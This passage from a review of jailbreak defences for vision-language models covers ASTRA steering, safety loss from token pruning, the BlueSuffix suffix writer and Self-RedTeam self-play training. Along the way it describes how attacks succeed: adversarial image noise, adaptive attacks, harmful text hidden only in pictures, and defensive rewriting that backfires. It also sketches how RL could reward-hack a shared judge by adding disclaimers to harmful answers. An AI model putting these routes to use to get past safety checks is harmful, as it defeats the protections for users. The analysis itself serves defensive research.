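Here $h_0$ is the average activation for ordinary questions about images, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Let $h_0 = (2, 4)$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. For a jailbreak with $h = (3, 4)$, the difference from the average is (1, 0), which points along $v$, so the cosine is 1. The length of $h$ is 5, so ASTRA subtracts 0.4 × 5 = 2 from the first coordinate, giving (1, 4). For a harmless request with $h = (2, 5)$, the difference is (0, 1), so the cosine is 0 and nothing changes. Without subtracting $h_0$, ASTRA would have changed the harmless activation too, because (2, 5) points partly along $v$.

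In an experiment on Qwen2-VL-7B, selecting the tokens and subtracting the average both mattered. With the weakest noise, the undefended model had an ASR of 67.3%. A steering vector built from the whole image reduced it to 46.8%, and one built from the 15 selected tokens to 6.1%. Without subtracting the average, the selected tokens reduced it only to 50.0%. These results are better evidence for the premise than SafePTR's count of distant tokens, because ASTRA selects its tokens by their measured effect on the answer. Selecting tokens helped much less against images with unlimited noise, where the whole-image vector left an ASR of 22.7% and the selected tokens 15.5%.

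Wang and colleagues then tested ASTRA on new images. In the main test, the images came from attacks on the undefended models. In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the model's parameters, the steering vector and every setting, and optimised the noise against the defended model. The table gives the range of ASRs, in per cent, across four noise limits.

| Model | No defence | ASTRA, main test | ASTRA, adaptive test |
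|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 44.6–53.6 | 9.1–15.5 | 13.6–24.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.8–56.4 | 4.6–13.6 | 30.0–34.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.3–76.4 | 5.0–18.2 | 58.2–69.1 |

Under the adaptive attack, ASTRA kept much of its effect on MiniGPT-4 and some of it on LLaVA. On Qwen2-VL, the attack raised the ASR almost to its undefended level, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that ASTRA provides robust protection "in most cases". ASTRA was more effective in a separate test of whether images could make the models write toxic text. Qwen2-VL's average toxicity score was 51% to 56% without a defence and 9% to 25% with ASTRA under the adaptive attack.

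The steering vector also gave some protection against other kinds of attack. GCG's ASR fell from 92.7% to 14.6% on LLaVA and from 81.8% to 30.9% on Qwen2-VL. The vector helped Qwen2-VL least on MM-SafetyBench's pictures of words, where the ASR fell from 38.8% to 33.8%. A direction learned from noisy images seems to have little to do with how this model processes a harmful request written in a picture.

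Wang and colleagues also measured over-refusal, using 250 questions from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless. Steering barely changed the share that the models answered, which went from 73.6% to 74.0% on Qwen2-VL. MM-Vet scores moved by about two points or less. Steering added 2% to the time per token on Qwen2-VL and less on the other two models.

### Protecting harmless answers from steering

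The simplest form of steering subtracts the same vector from every activation, and Wang and colleagues found that this badly damaged ordinary answers. ASTRA's cosine term limits the damage, but steering still removes part of a harmless request's activation if that activation points along the steering vector. Two later methods try to prevent this by restricting how steering can change an activation.

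SafeSteer (2025) confines the steering vector to a small set of directions related to safety, so that it carries less unrelated information. Null-space steering (2026) requires the change to be zero for known harmless inputs. If the columns of a matrix $H$ are activations from harmless inputs and a matrix $\Delta$ produces the change, the condition is

$$\Delta H = 0$$

This is a stricter version of the constraint in SafeLLM, which limits how much an edit to the weights may disturb benign text. In the two-coordinate example, if harmless activations varied only along the second coordinate, $\Delta$ could respond to the first coordinate and ignore the second. The condition gives no guarantee for harmless requests that are unlike the samples in $H$. Harmless questions about medicine or weapons are the most likely to fall outside the guarantee, because their activations may resemble those of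 harmful requests. The condition also prevents $\Delta$ from correcting a jailbreak whose activation lies entirely within the directions that harmless activations occupy.

### How pruning tokens for speed can weaken safety

Developers also remove visual tokens to make models run faster. In *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects resistance to jailbreaks. Four of them had also worked on SafePTR. They compared eight ways of reducing the number of tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, with random pruning as a control. The ASR is an average over MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K.

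| Method | Tokens removed | ASR (%) | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Random pruning | 75% | 52.7 | 63.0 |
| Six methods that keep the most important tokens | 75% | 59.8–63.2 | 61.1–64.3 |
| LLaVA-MQT | 99.3% | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | 99.8% | 32.0 | 64.6 |

All six pruning methods that choose tokens by importance raised the attack success rate by 6 to 9 points, while the model's scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about 3. A developer who prunes tokens to speed up a model and then tests it only on ordinary tasks could easily miss the increase. Random pruning removed just as many tokens without raising the attack success rate, so the increase must come from which tokens the other methods keep.

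The proposed explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a token draws information from other tokens. Attention weights add up to one, so removing some tokens increases the share that goes to the rest. Let $S$ be the total unnormalised attention to harmful parts of the image and $N$ the total to everything else. The harmful share is

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S + N}$$

Pruning methods tend to discard the background and keep prominent objects, which in these attacks are often the harmful ones. If $S = 2$ and $N = 6$, the share is 0.25. If pruning reduces $N$ to 1 and leaves $S$ the same, the share rises to 0.67. Random pruning reduces both by about the same proportion, so the share stays roughly unchanged.

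A direct test supports this account. On MM-SafetyBench, removing only the background raised the ASR from 59.4% to 65.9%, and removing the foreground lowered it to 50.0%. A second experiment, which varied how concentrated the attention to image tokens was, is less conclusive. The ASR rose from 58% to 65% as attention became more concentrated, but accuracy on science questions also varied between 60% and 69%, so the model's general ability changed too. The low ASRs of LLaVA-Mini and LLaVA-MQT are also weak evidence, because these models learn to compress the whole image into a few tokens, and that training could have changed their safety in other ways.

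Wang and colleagues propose a fix called Safety-Aware Pruning. It scores each visual token left after pruning by multiplying the attention the token receives by its distance from a safety instruction, a measure SafePTR also uses. They argue that distance alone isn't enough, because a token far from the instruction can do little harm if the model hardly attends to it. The method reduces attention to the 10 highest-scoring tokens by 60% and moves the removed attention to randomly chosen tokens that the pruning had discarded.

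With TRIM, one of the six pruning methods, the fix lowered the average ASR from 62.3% to 50.2% and barely changed performance on ordinary tasks. Answers took 57.2 milliseconds, compared with 55.9 for TRIM alone and 94.3 with no pruning. The fix undoes the harm pruning does to safety, but the model is still about as easy to jailbreak as it was before pruning.

Also applying the same steps to text tokens reduced the ASR much further, to 20.0% on MM-SafetyBench and 8.2% on FigStep. Wang and colleagues don't report this version's scores on ordinary tasks. They didn't test either version against an adaptive attack, and argue that an attacker would have to allow for many possible pruning methods, though that would not protect a system whose pruning method is public.

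The random-pruning results also suggest that most of these attacks don't depend on a few particular visual tokens. If an attack depended on four specific tokens, removing 80% of tokens at random would leave all four in place less than 0.2% of the time. Yet on MM-SafetyBench, removing that many lowered the ASR only from 59.4% to 55.6%. Even with 99% of the visual tokens removed, 34.9% of attacks succeeded. In these attacks, the harmful content must be available from many visual tokens or from the accompanying text. One reason may be that the image encoder mixes information between patches before passing tokens to the language model.

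SafePTR's very low ASRs may therefore be due in good part to the text tokens it removes, but its ablation tests do not separate text pruning from image pruning. ASTRA's experiment still supports the premise better, but it used optimised noise, and none of these studies repeated the random-pruning test on images with that noise.

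## BlueSuffix: a defensive suffix writer trained by reinforcement learning

SafePTR, DTR and ASTRA all work on a model's hidden states, so outsiders cannot use them to protect a commercial model available only through an online service. BlueSuffix changes only the model's input. A small language model writes a new piece of defensive text, called the suffix, for each request.

Zhao and colleagues call their approach blue-teaming, which means building or training a defender, as opposed to red-teaming, which searches for attacks that break a model. They train the suffix writer by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different outputs and the rewarded ones become more likely. The attack method stays fixed during training, unlike in self-play, where an attacker trains alongside the defender.

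### One request through the pipeline

An attacker might send LLaVA a photograph containing optimised noise and word a request for help with fraud as an academic question.

The photograph first goes through DiffPure, a method from 2022 for removing adversarial noise. DiffPure relies on a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. It begins by adding noise to the attacker's image $x_0$ in $S$ small steps:

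$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,x_{s-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\alpha_s$, slightly below 1, controls how much of the previous image remains. The diffusion model then works backwards from the noisy image to a clean one.

An invented example shows why adding noise can help remove an adversarial change. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha_s$ is 0.98 for 20 steps. These steps multiply every pixel value by $\sqrt{0.98^{20}} \approx 0.82$ and add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.58. An adversarial change of 0.06 shrinks to 0.05, less than a tenth of that standard deviation, so the diffusion model is unlikely to restore it. A contrast of 1.5 between a dark shape and a light background shrinks only to 1.2 and extends over many pixels, so the shape survives. More steps would remove larger adversarial changes, but also more of the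 picture's fine detail.

The text goes to GPT-4o or the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct for rewriting. Zhao and colleagues instruct the model to look for a hidden security or ethical risk in the question. It should return the question unchanged unless it finds one, in which case it should rewrite the question so that another model will recognise the risk and refuse. In a published example, the rewritten question repeats the original request and then warns that it may be malicious.

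Next, a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, takes the rewritten question and generates a suffix of fixed length. The suffix usually works as a hint or reminder when the request is harmful, and it encourages LLaVA to answer when the request is harmless. LLaVA then receives the cleaned photograph, the rewritten question and the suffix, and answers as usual.

BlueSuffix passes every request to the target model, so the system as a whole is not a detector of malicious prompts, as Zhao and colleagues stress. But its rewriting step does include detection, because GPT-4o has to decide which questions are risky. The experiments do not compare BlueSuffix with a simpler defence that refuses every request GPT-4o flags. A likely advantage of passing flagged requests on is that the target model can still answer them if GPT-4o raised a false alarm.

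They also claim that the rewriting doesn't change a request's meaning. To check this, they had GPT-4o rate how similar the original prompts were to the final text, including the suffix, and the average was 4.82 out of 5. The scoring guide awards a 5 whenever the main idea or context is similar, so a question paired with a warning about that question could score well. The result therefore supports only the weaker claim that the topic stays the same.

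### Training the suffix writer

Each training step starts with a cleaned image and a rewritten text $\hat{x}_t$. GPT-2 writes a suffix $u$, LLaVA produces an answer $y$, and GPT-4o judges the answer. The reward $R(y)$ is 1 if the answer is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. If $\pi$ is the suffix writer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original GPT-2, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_t)}\Big[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_t)\big)\Big]$$

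The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the writer's KL divergence from the original GPT-2, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

GPT-2 takes only text as input, so the image can influence it only through the reward during training. A suffix that fails because of something in the image gets a reward of 0, which makes similar suffixes less likely. In use, GPT-2 has no information about the image beyond what the text reveals, so prompts with the same text but different images get suffixes drawn from the same probability distribution.

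The gradients that train the suffix writer come from the probabilities that GPT-2 gave to its own suffix, and the judge returns a single number. Zhao and colleagues say that the suffix writer uses "bimodal gradients", but their algorithm doesn't compute any gradient through LLaVA or the image. The method can therefore be used on a model whose internals are secret.

The KL penalty has a simple effect if we suppose that each suffix either always works or never works. The best possible writer is then

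$$\pi^*(u) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\, e^{R(u)/\beta}$$

Every suffix that works becomes more likely by the same factor relative to those that don't, so the working suffixes keep their original proportions. Suppose 80% of the original GPT-2's suffixes lead to a harmless answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the share rises to 97%. With $\beta = 2$, the factor is about 1.6 and the share rises only to 87%. With no penalty, a writer could get the full reward by repeating one successful suffix for every request. Zhao and colleagues say they included the penalty to prevent this, which is known as mode collapse. They don't report their value of $\beta$.

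### One PPO update

Nobody knows in advance which suffixes work, so no formula gives the best writer directly. Zhao and colleagues train the writer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples outputs, scores them and changes the model by a limited amount. Developers often use this 2017 method to train language models on human preferences. Hugging Face's documentation for its implementation, *PPO Trainer*, cites early work on this.

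This invented update uses two suffixes for the same harmful request, with $\beta = 0.5$. The log ratio, $\log \pi(u) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(u)$, is an estimate of the KL divergence based on a single suffix.

| Suffix | LLaVA's answer | Reward | Log ratio | Score | Score minus expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder to consider the law | Refuses | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| An unrelated remark | Complies | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

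The reminder is already about 1.5 times as likely as it was under the original GPT-2 ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$), so its score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A second part of the training system predicts an average score of 0.6 for this request. A suffix's advantage, $A$, is its score minus this prediction. PPO makes the reminder more likely and the unrelated remark less likely.

PPO limits the size of the change as follows. Let $r$ be a suffix's probability under the updated writer divided by its probability before the update. PPO maximises

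$$\min\big(rA,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the reminder's contribution grows until the suffix is 20% more likely and then stops growing. The remark's contribution stops growing when the suffix is 20% less likely. One lucky answer therefore can't change the writer very much. In practice, PPO usually applies this rule to each token of the suffix, but the principle is the same.

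PPO can also earn rewards in ways the developer did not intend. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning* describes how PPO exploited features of the text-generation software during development. Plots of the log probabilities, a stand-in for the KL divergence, helped to investigate the problem.

BlueSuffix's training used batches of 32 and stopped when the average reward passed 0.95, after about 300 epochs. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the only model used to generate responses during training. The training prompts came from applying BAP, the attack that alters the image and text together, to questions from MM-SafetyBench.

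### Results against BAP and other attacks

Zhao and colleagues compared BlueSuffix with DiffPure, Safety Prompt and a combination of the two. Safety Prompt is a defensive instruction optimised to move harmful requests along the model's refusal direction. The table gives the ASR in per cent under BAP, averaged over the 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench. For Gemini, the attacker made the adversarial images using LLaVA.

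| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.02 | 62.26 | 58.48 | 40.98 |
| DiffPure | 32.47 | 22.83 | 25.25 | 2.73 |
| Safety Prompt | 28.36 | 21.42 | 22.68 | 2.22 |
| DiffPure and Safety Prompt | 11.84 | 16.07 | 19.29 | 2.92 |
| BlueSuffix | 4.65 | 9.37 | 6.78 | 0.47 |

BlueSuffix did best on every model, and it also beat VLGuard, R2D2 and CAT wherever Zhao and colleagues compared them. They emphasise a gain of at least 23 points on LLaVA, but that is measured against defences that protect only the image or only the text. Compared with DiffPure and Safety Prompt together, the gain is 7 points on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and 13 on InstructBLIP. These gains are still substantial, since they remove between two fifths and two thirds of the harmful answers left by the combined defence.

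The Gemini result is weak evidence of how well the suffix writer works, because there was very little left for a suffix to improve. Each of the simpler defences alone brought the ASR below 3%, and without BAP, Gemini gave harmful answers to only 1.88% of the same questions.

VAA, ImgJP, GCG and AutoDAN never succeeded against BlueSuffix on any of the four models. On LLaVA without a defence, their success rates ranged from 57.5% to 80%. None of these attacks was used in training, so the result shows that the defence as a whole works against attacks other than BAP. The tests used 40 prompts for VAA and 100 for each of the others. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7% after no successes in 40 attempts. As in SafeMLLM's tests, they are not fully independent.

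With DiffPure alone, ImgJP still had an ASR of 45% on LLaVA and VAA had 42.5%, so the text steps must account for much of BlueSuffix's success even against image attacks. This may be because VAA and ImgJP hide adversarial noise in the image but ask for harmful help in ordinary words, which GPT-4o can easily recognise. GCG and AutoDAN also put the request in the text. Zhao and colleagues did not test BlueSuffix without its rewriter or its suffix writer on these four attacks, so the zeros cannot be attributed to either part.

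SafeMLLM faced attacks optimised against the defended model. BlueSuffix's threat model excludes such attacks, so the two defences' near-zero results come from tests that were not equally demanding. Zhao and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of BAP, designed against the defence.

Unlike FigStep, none of these attacks hides the harmful words only in the picture. BlueSuffix looks vulnerable to that kind of attack, because large printed letters would survive DiffPure and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-2 reads the image. If the text just asks the model to follow a list in the picture, the rewriter may find nothing suspicious.

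### New questions from RedTeam-2K

A better test of what the suffix writer learned uses questions it has not encountered before. Zhao and colleagues took 2,000 harmful questions from RedTeam-2K and sent them first as plain requests with clean images and then with BAP. The ASR in per cent, without and with BlueSuffix, was:

| Model | Plain requests | BAP |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.80 → 8.00 | 80.20 → 7.05 |
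| MiniGPT-4 | 29.15 → 16.95 | 82.20 → 14.90 |
| InstructBLIP | 30.05 → 10.10 | 77.05 → 9.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, images made on LLaVA | 3.25 → 2.40 | 52.95 → 2.50 |

The protection carried over well. On LLaVA, about 9% of the attacks that worked without a defence still worked with BlueSuffix, compared with about 8% on MM-SafetyBench. BlueSuffix also helped the other three models, although its suffix writer was trained only on LLaVA's answers.

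With BlueSuffix in place, BAP was no more effective than a plain harmful request on any of the three open models. The defence appears to remove the attack's advantage, leaving only each model's usual rate of harmful answers to plain requests. For MiniGPT-4, that rate is about one in six.

But these results do not isolate the suffix writer's effect either. DiffPure and the rewriter need no training on MM-SafetyBench, so they should work about as well on new questions as on old ones. They may provide most of the protection on RedTeam-2K, with the trained suffix adding little. Running the pipeline without the suffix would have shown how much it contributes.

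### Which part does the work

On MM-SafetyBench, Zhao and colleagues did test the parts separately. The table shows the ASR in per cent under BAP.

| Parts in use | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.02 | 62.26 |
| Image cleaning | 32.47 | 22.83 |
| Rewriting | 22.44 | 18.23 |
| Suffix | 22.63 | 16.70 |
| Rewriting and image cleaning | 18.19 | 14.94 |
| Suffix and image cleaning | 19.77 | 14.28 |
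| Rewriting and suffix | 15.42 | 14.11 |
| All three | 4.65 | 9.37 |

Rewriting alone gives a drop of 38.6 points on LLaVA, about two thirds of the total reduction. It requires no training, only a strong language model and a page of instructions. The suffix alone does equally well, which is impressive for a model as small as GPT-2. The suffix also beats Safety Prompt by about 6 points on LLaVA and 5 on MiniGPT-4, but that comparison favours the suffix writer because it trained on BAP prompts from this dataset.

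The suffix writer contributes 13.5 points to the complete system on LLaVA and 5.6 on MiniGPT-4, measured as the difference between the last row and the row for rewriting and image cleaning. Part of the larger effect on LLaVA may be specific to that model, since its answers supplied the rewards.

On LLaVA, image cleaning helps most when the rewriter and the suffix are both in use. It lowers the ASR by 4 points when added to the rewriter alone, by 3 when added to the suffix alone, and by almost 11 when added to both. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gains to the purifiers, which weaken the attacks during training and so help to produce a better suffix writer. Another possible reason is that the suffix writer was trained on rewritten text and rewarded based on answers to cleaned images, so removing either step means it no longer works under the conditions it was trained for. If so, a writer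 trained without image cleaning might do better without it than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues report that training without the purifiers also gives good protection but does more harm to ordinary answers, though they publish no figures for this.

The off-the-shelf combination of DiffPure and Safety Prompt had an ASR of 11.84% on LLaVA, lower than any pair of BlueSuffix's parts, including the trained suffix with DiffPure. The suffix writer is therefore not clearly better than a good fixed instruction when GPT-4o does not rewrite the question first. The paper does not report results for the rewriter and DiffPure with Safety Prompt in place of the suffix, which would show whether writing a different suffix for each request is worth the effort.

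The results by topic in the first version of the paper show more clearly how much BlueSuffix depends on rewriting. With the suffix and image cleaning but no rewriting, BAP still succeeded on LLaVA 50% of the time for malware, 53% for physical harm and 55% for privacy violations. Adding rewriting reduced those rates to 9%, 5% and 5%.

The defence also works with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the rewriter instead of GPT-4o. The ASR was 4.98% on LLaVA and 6.16% on MiniGPT-4 with Llama, compared with 4.65% and 9.37% with GPT-4o. An operator could therefore run the whole pipeline on its own computers. Zhao and colleagues don't report the added delay, which would be useful to know because each request has to pass through a diffusion model and two language models before the VLM can start.

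### When rewriting strengthens an attack

Rewriting can also make attacks more successful. In MM-SafetyBench's financial advice category, BAP's ASR was 4.19% on both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 without a defence. When Zhao and colleagues used the rewriter alone, it rose to 19.76% on LLaVA and 20.96% on MiniGPT-4.

They explain that the models recognised the original requests as harmful but often answered the rewritten ones with harmful content and a disclaimer. The rewriter adds both detail and warnings to a request. A model that takes the warnings as advice about tone, instead of a reason to refuse, may answer more fully than it would have answered the original.

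The suffix reduced the problem but did not remove it. With rewriting and the suffix, the ASR was 12.57% on LLaVA and 10.18% on MiniGPT-4. The full system lowered the ASR to 2.40% on LLaVA, below that model's rate with no defence, but only to 7.19% on MiniGPT-4, still above its rate with no defence. With Llama as the rewriter, the full system's ASR was 1.20% on both models, so the problem may come from how GPT-4o rewrites these questions.

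The increases occur only in a topic where the attacks rarely worked, and they hardly affect the averages. But they show that a defence that edits a request can turn a failed attack into a successful one, a risk that doesn't arise when the defence refuses the request or leaves it unchanged.

### The cost to harmless requests

To measure BlueSuffix's effect on ordinary use, Zhao and colleagues paired 500 AlpacaEval questions with harmless images and had GPT-4o judge whether LLaVA answered them properly. The share of good answers fell from 81.6% to 78.0% with BlueSuffix. It was 78.8% with DiffPure alone, 74.8% with Safety Prompt alone, and 74.0% with both.

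BlueSuffix thus did less damage than the other text-based defences, and the rewriter and suffix added almost nothing to the loss from DiffPure. This is a good result for a system that adds text to every prompt, although differences of a few answers in 500 could be due to chance.

AlpacaEval is a text benchmark, so its questions don't depend on the accompanying picture. It therefore doesn't measure whether image cleaning makes LLaVA worse at reading labels, charts or small print, the details that added noise is most likely to erase. MM-Vet, on which many of the other defences were tested, would have been more informative.

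The evaluation also omits harmless questions on sensitive subjects. These matter especially for BlueSuffix because its rewriter looks for subtle risks and then tries to produce a refusal. A nurse asking about overdoses or a tenant asking about locks could easily receive an unnecessary warning. MM-SafetyBench includes questions about health, law and personal finance, and counts fewer answers to them as an improvement in safety. On LLaVA, the ASR for health consultation dropped from 14.68% to 0.92%, though some users would have wanted a careful answer to those questions.

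### Whether the main test measures memory

Both the suffix writer's training and the headline result of 4.65% used BAP prompts from MM-SafetyBench. Zhao and colleagues describe no separate test questions, so the writer may have been trained on the same prompts used to evaluate it.

The final score is what one would expect if the main test measured the writer on its training data. Training stopped when the average reward exceeded 0.95, and an ASR of 4.65% means that 95.35% of the answers were harmless. The closeness of these figures could also be a coincidence, as a writer that generalised well might reach the same score.

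The two versions of Zhao and colleagues' paper describe the training data differently. In the first, from October 2024, the writer is described as trained only on the financial advice topic. In the later version, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, it is described as trained on all 13 topics. Yet the BlueSuffix results for BAP on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Gemini are identical in both versions to two decimal places, and so are the RedTeam-2K results for the models that appear in both. One description is probably wrong, or the results did not come from the writer described.

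The 4.65% average would be strong evidence of generalisation if the writer had trained only on financial advice, because the other 12 topics would be new to it. It is much weaker evidence if the writer trained on all 13. The RedTeam-2K result is safer to rely on, because those questions are new under either description. It also suggests that the complete pipeline doesn't depend on having memorised particular questions. However, it doesn't test a new attack, since BAP prepared the prompts in both cases.

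### One model as rewriter, reward and judge

GPT-4o rewrites the questions, supplies the training reward and decides in the final tests whether an answer is harmful. Using the same model for the last two roles is the most serious overlap, because reinforcement learning optimizes for whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one suffix makes LLaVA refuse half of the time and give an openly harmful answer the other half, for an average reward of 0.5. A second suffix never makes LLaVA refuse, but adds cautionary language to its harmful answers, and the judge mistakenly rates 70% of them safe. PPO would train the suffix writer toward the second suffix, because its average reward is 0.7. A final test with the same judge would then give an ASR of 30%, although every answer was harmful.

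There is no direct evidence that this happened to BlueSuffix, and the KL penalty makes extreme behaviour less likely. The risk is still plausible, because Zhao and colleagues found harmful answers with disclaimers when rewriting backfired. They also asked the judge whether an answer gives a thorough explanation of the harmful request, and told it to pass anything that is not malicious, unsafe or unethical. An irrelevant or muddled answer can therefore earn as much reward as a clear refusal. That is reasonable if the only aim is to prevent harm, but it means a low ASR does not guarantee sensible responses.

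They made one check with a different tool, the Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text sounds from 0 to 1. LLaVA's average score was 0.075 for plain requests, 0.201 under BAP and 0.027 with BlueSuffix, which is about the same as for a friendly greeting. This supports the overall conclusion, but toxicity mostly means insulting or hateful language, so polite instructions for committing fraud could score very low. Zhao and colleagues themselves say the tool may be unsuitable for judging jailbreaks. Human ratings of a few hundred answers, like those in the textual unlearning experiment, would be much better evidence.

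### Whether the suffix uses the image

Zhao and colleagues argue that the suffix improves the use of cross-modal information, meaning the image and text in combination. Their evidence is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from knowing another. Here it would be zero if the image and text had no bearing on LLaVA's answer, and as high as possible if they determined the answer completely.

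For 50 pairs of cleaned images and rewritten texts, Zhao and colleagues estimated these values:

| Input | Mutual information with the answer |
|---|---|
| Image | 1.41 |
| Text | 2.78 |
| Image and text | 4.37 |
| Image, text and suffix | 4.47 |

They call the increase from 4.37 to 4.47 "strong evidence" for their claim. But true mutual information can never fall when another variable is added to the input. Let $X$ be the image and text together, $U$ the suffix and $Y$ the answer. Then

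$$I(X, U; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(U; Y \mid X)$$

The last term is the information the suffix adds about the answer once the image and the text are known. It cannot be negative, so no suffix, good or bad, can lower the true total.

A rise in mutual information also does not show that the suffix is related to the image. Suppose a coin toss decided whether to add "answer in French" or "answer in German" to each prompt. Knowing the instruction would let us predict a lot about the model's answer, so the mutual information would rise, even though the choice of instruction did not depend on the image or the question.

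The size of the increase is also hard to trust. Zhao and colleagues estimated mutual information from the distances between neighbouring examples, but they used only 50 examples, which is very few for data as complex as images and paragraphs of text. The increase is only 2.4%, and they give no margin of error. They also chose pairs that LLaVA answered safely with or without the suffix, so the measurement comes from cases where the suffix made no difference to safety.

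A more direct test would train a second suffix writer in the same way but give LLaVA a blank image each time. If the two writers protected LLaVA equally well against BAP, the first would have learned nothing useful from the pictures. BAP's image perturbation does not depend on the question, so the first writer may have had little to learn from the pictures beyond which suffixes generally work against that kind of image.

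## Training the attacker and the defender together

BlueSuffix trained its suffix writer on a single fixed attack, BAP. A defender trained this way can earn its full reward by recognising patterns specific to that attack, such as a favoured framing, and may fail against attacks that lack them. Training on more attacks helps, but an attacker who studies the finished model can still look for attacks that the training didn't cover.

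Joint training replaces the collection of attacks with an attacker that learns. Once the defender refuses one kind of attack, that attack stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. SafeMLLM's inner attack step also adapts to the current model, but it starts a new search in every round. In joint training, the attacker is usually a language model, so it can apply what it learned in earlier rounds to new requests.

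Most of the evidence comes from text models. The largest study, GPT-Red, mainly reports on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions from a source with no authority to give them, such as a web page. This failure differs from answering a harmful question.

### The game and its rewards

The attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $a$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes a reply $d$, and a judge gives the pair a score $r(a,d)$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

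$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(a, d)\big]$$

An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe one scores 0 or more, depending on how useful it is. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this game into a training method called Self-RedTeam. A single text model plays both attacker and defender, reasoning privately before it writes in either role. The attacker rewrites plain requests. The aim is to make harmful requests harder to recognise and harmless ones look suspicious while remaining harmless.

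A classifier then labels the prompt and the reply. There is one reward for whether the reply is harmful and another for whether the defender was right to refuse or answer. If both are worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Useful answer | +2 | −2 |
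| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in the last row discourage over-refusal. A defender that refuses everything loses two points on each harmless prompt, and the attacker gains by provoking such refusals. The attacker also earns a separate reward for preserving the original request's intent, so that the defender keeps training on both harmful and harmless prompts.

### What the theorem promises

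Liu and colleagues prove that the defender replies safely to every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

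The proof assumes that refusals score at least 0 and that the attacker can send any prompt. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, so the theorem offers no protection against the judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues say the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Their training also includes rewards outside the zero-sum game, such as the one for preserving intent. They treat these rewards as constraints on the players, so the guarantee covers only attackers that satisfy them.

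The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. For example, a defender might answer some prompt harmfully half the time, scoring −1, and very usefully the other half, scoring +1, for an average of 0. If the attacker can already hold the score to 0 with requests that deserve a refusal, it gains nothing by sending this prompt, and the defender gains nothing by improving its reply to a prompt it never receives. The game can therefore be at equilibrium even though the defender would answer that prompt harmfully half the time. The theorem is a good argument for the design of the game but is little evidence about any particular trained model.

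### More varied attacks, and a better defender

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender, to test whether a changing defender leads to more varied attacks. With the fixed defender, the attacker reused a few ideas, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its starting requests were unrelated. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. Self-RedTeam's attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning.

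But training against a defender that kept changing was not enough to make the attacks diverse. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all.

They also compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained by reinforcement learning without an attacker. Both defenders received extra training on ordinary answers to preserve their conversational ability. For Qwen2.5-14B, the ASR in per cent on four sets of adversarial text prompts was:

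| Test | Original model | Defender trained alone | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

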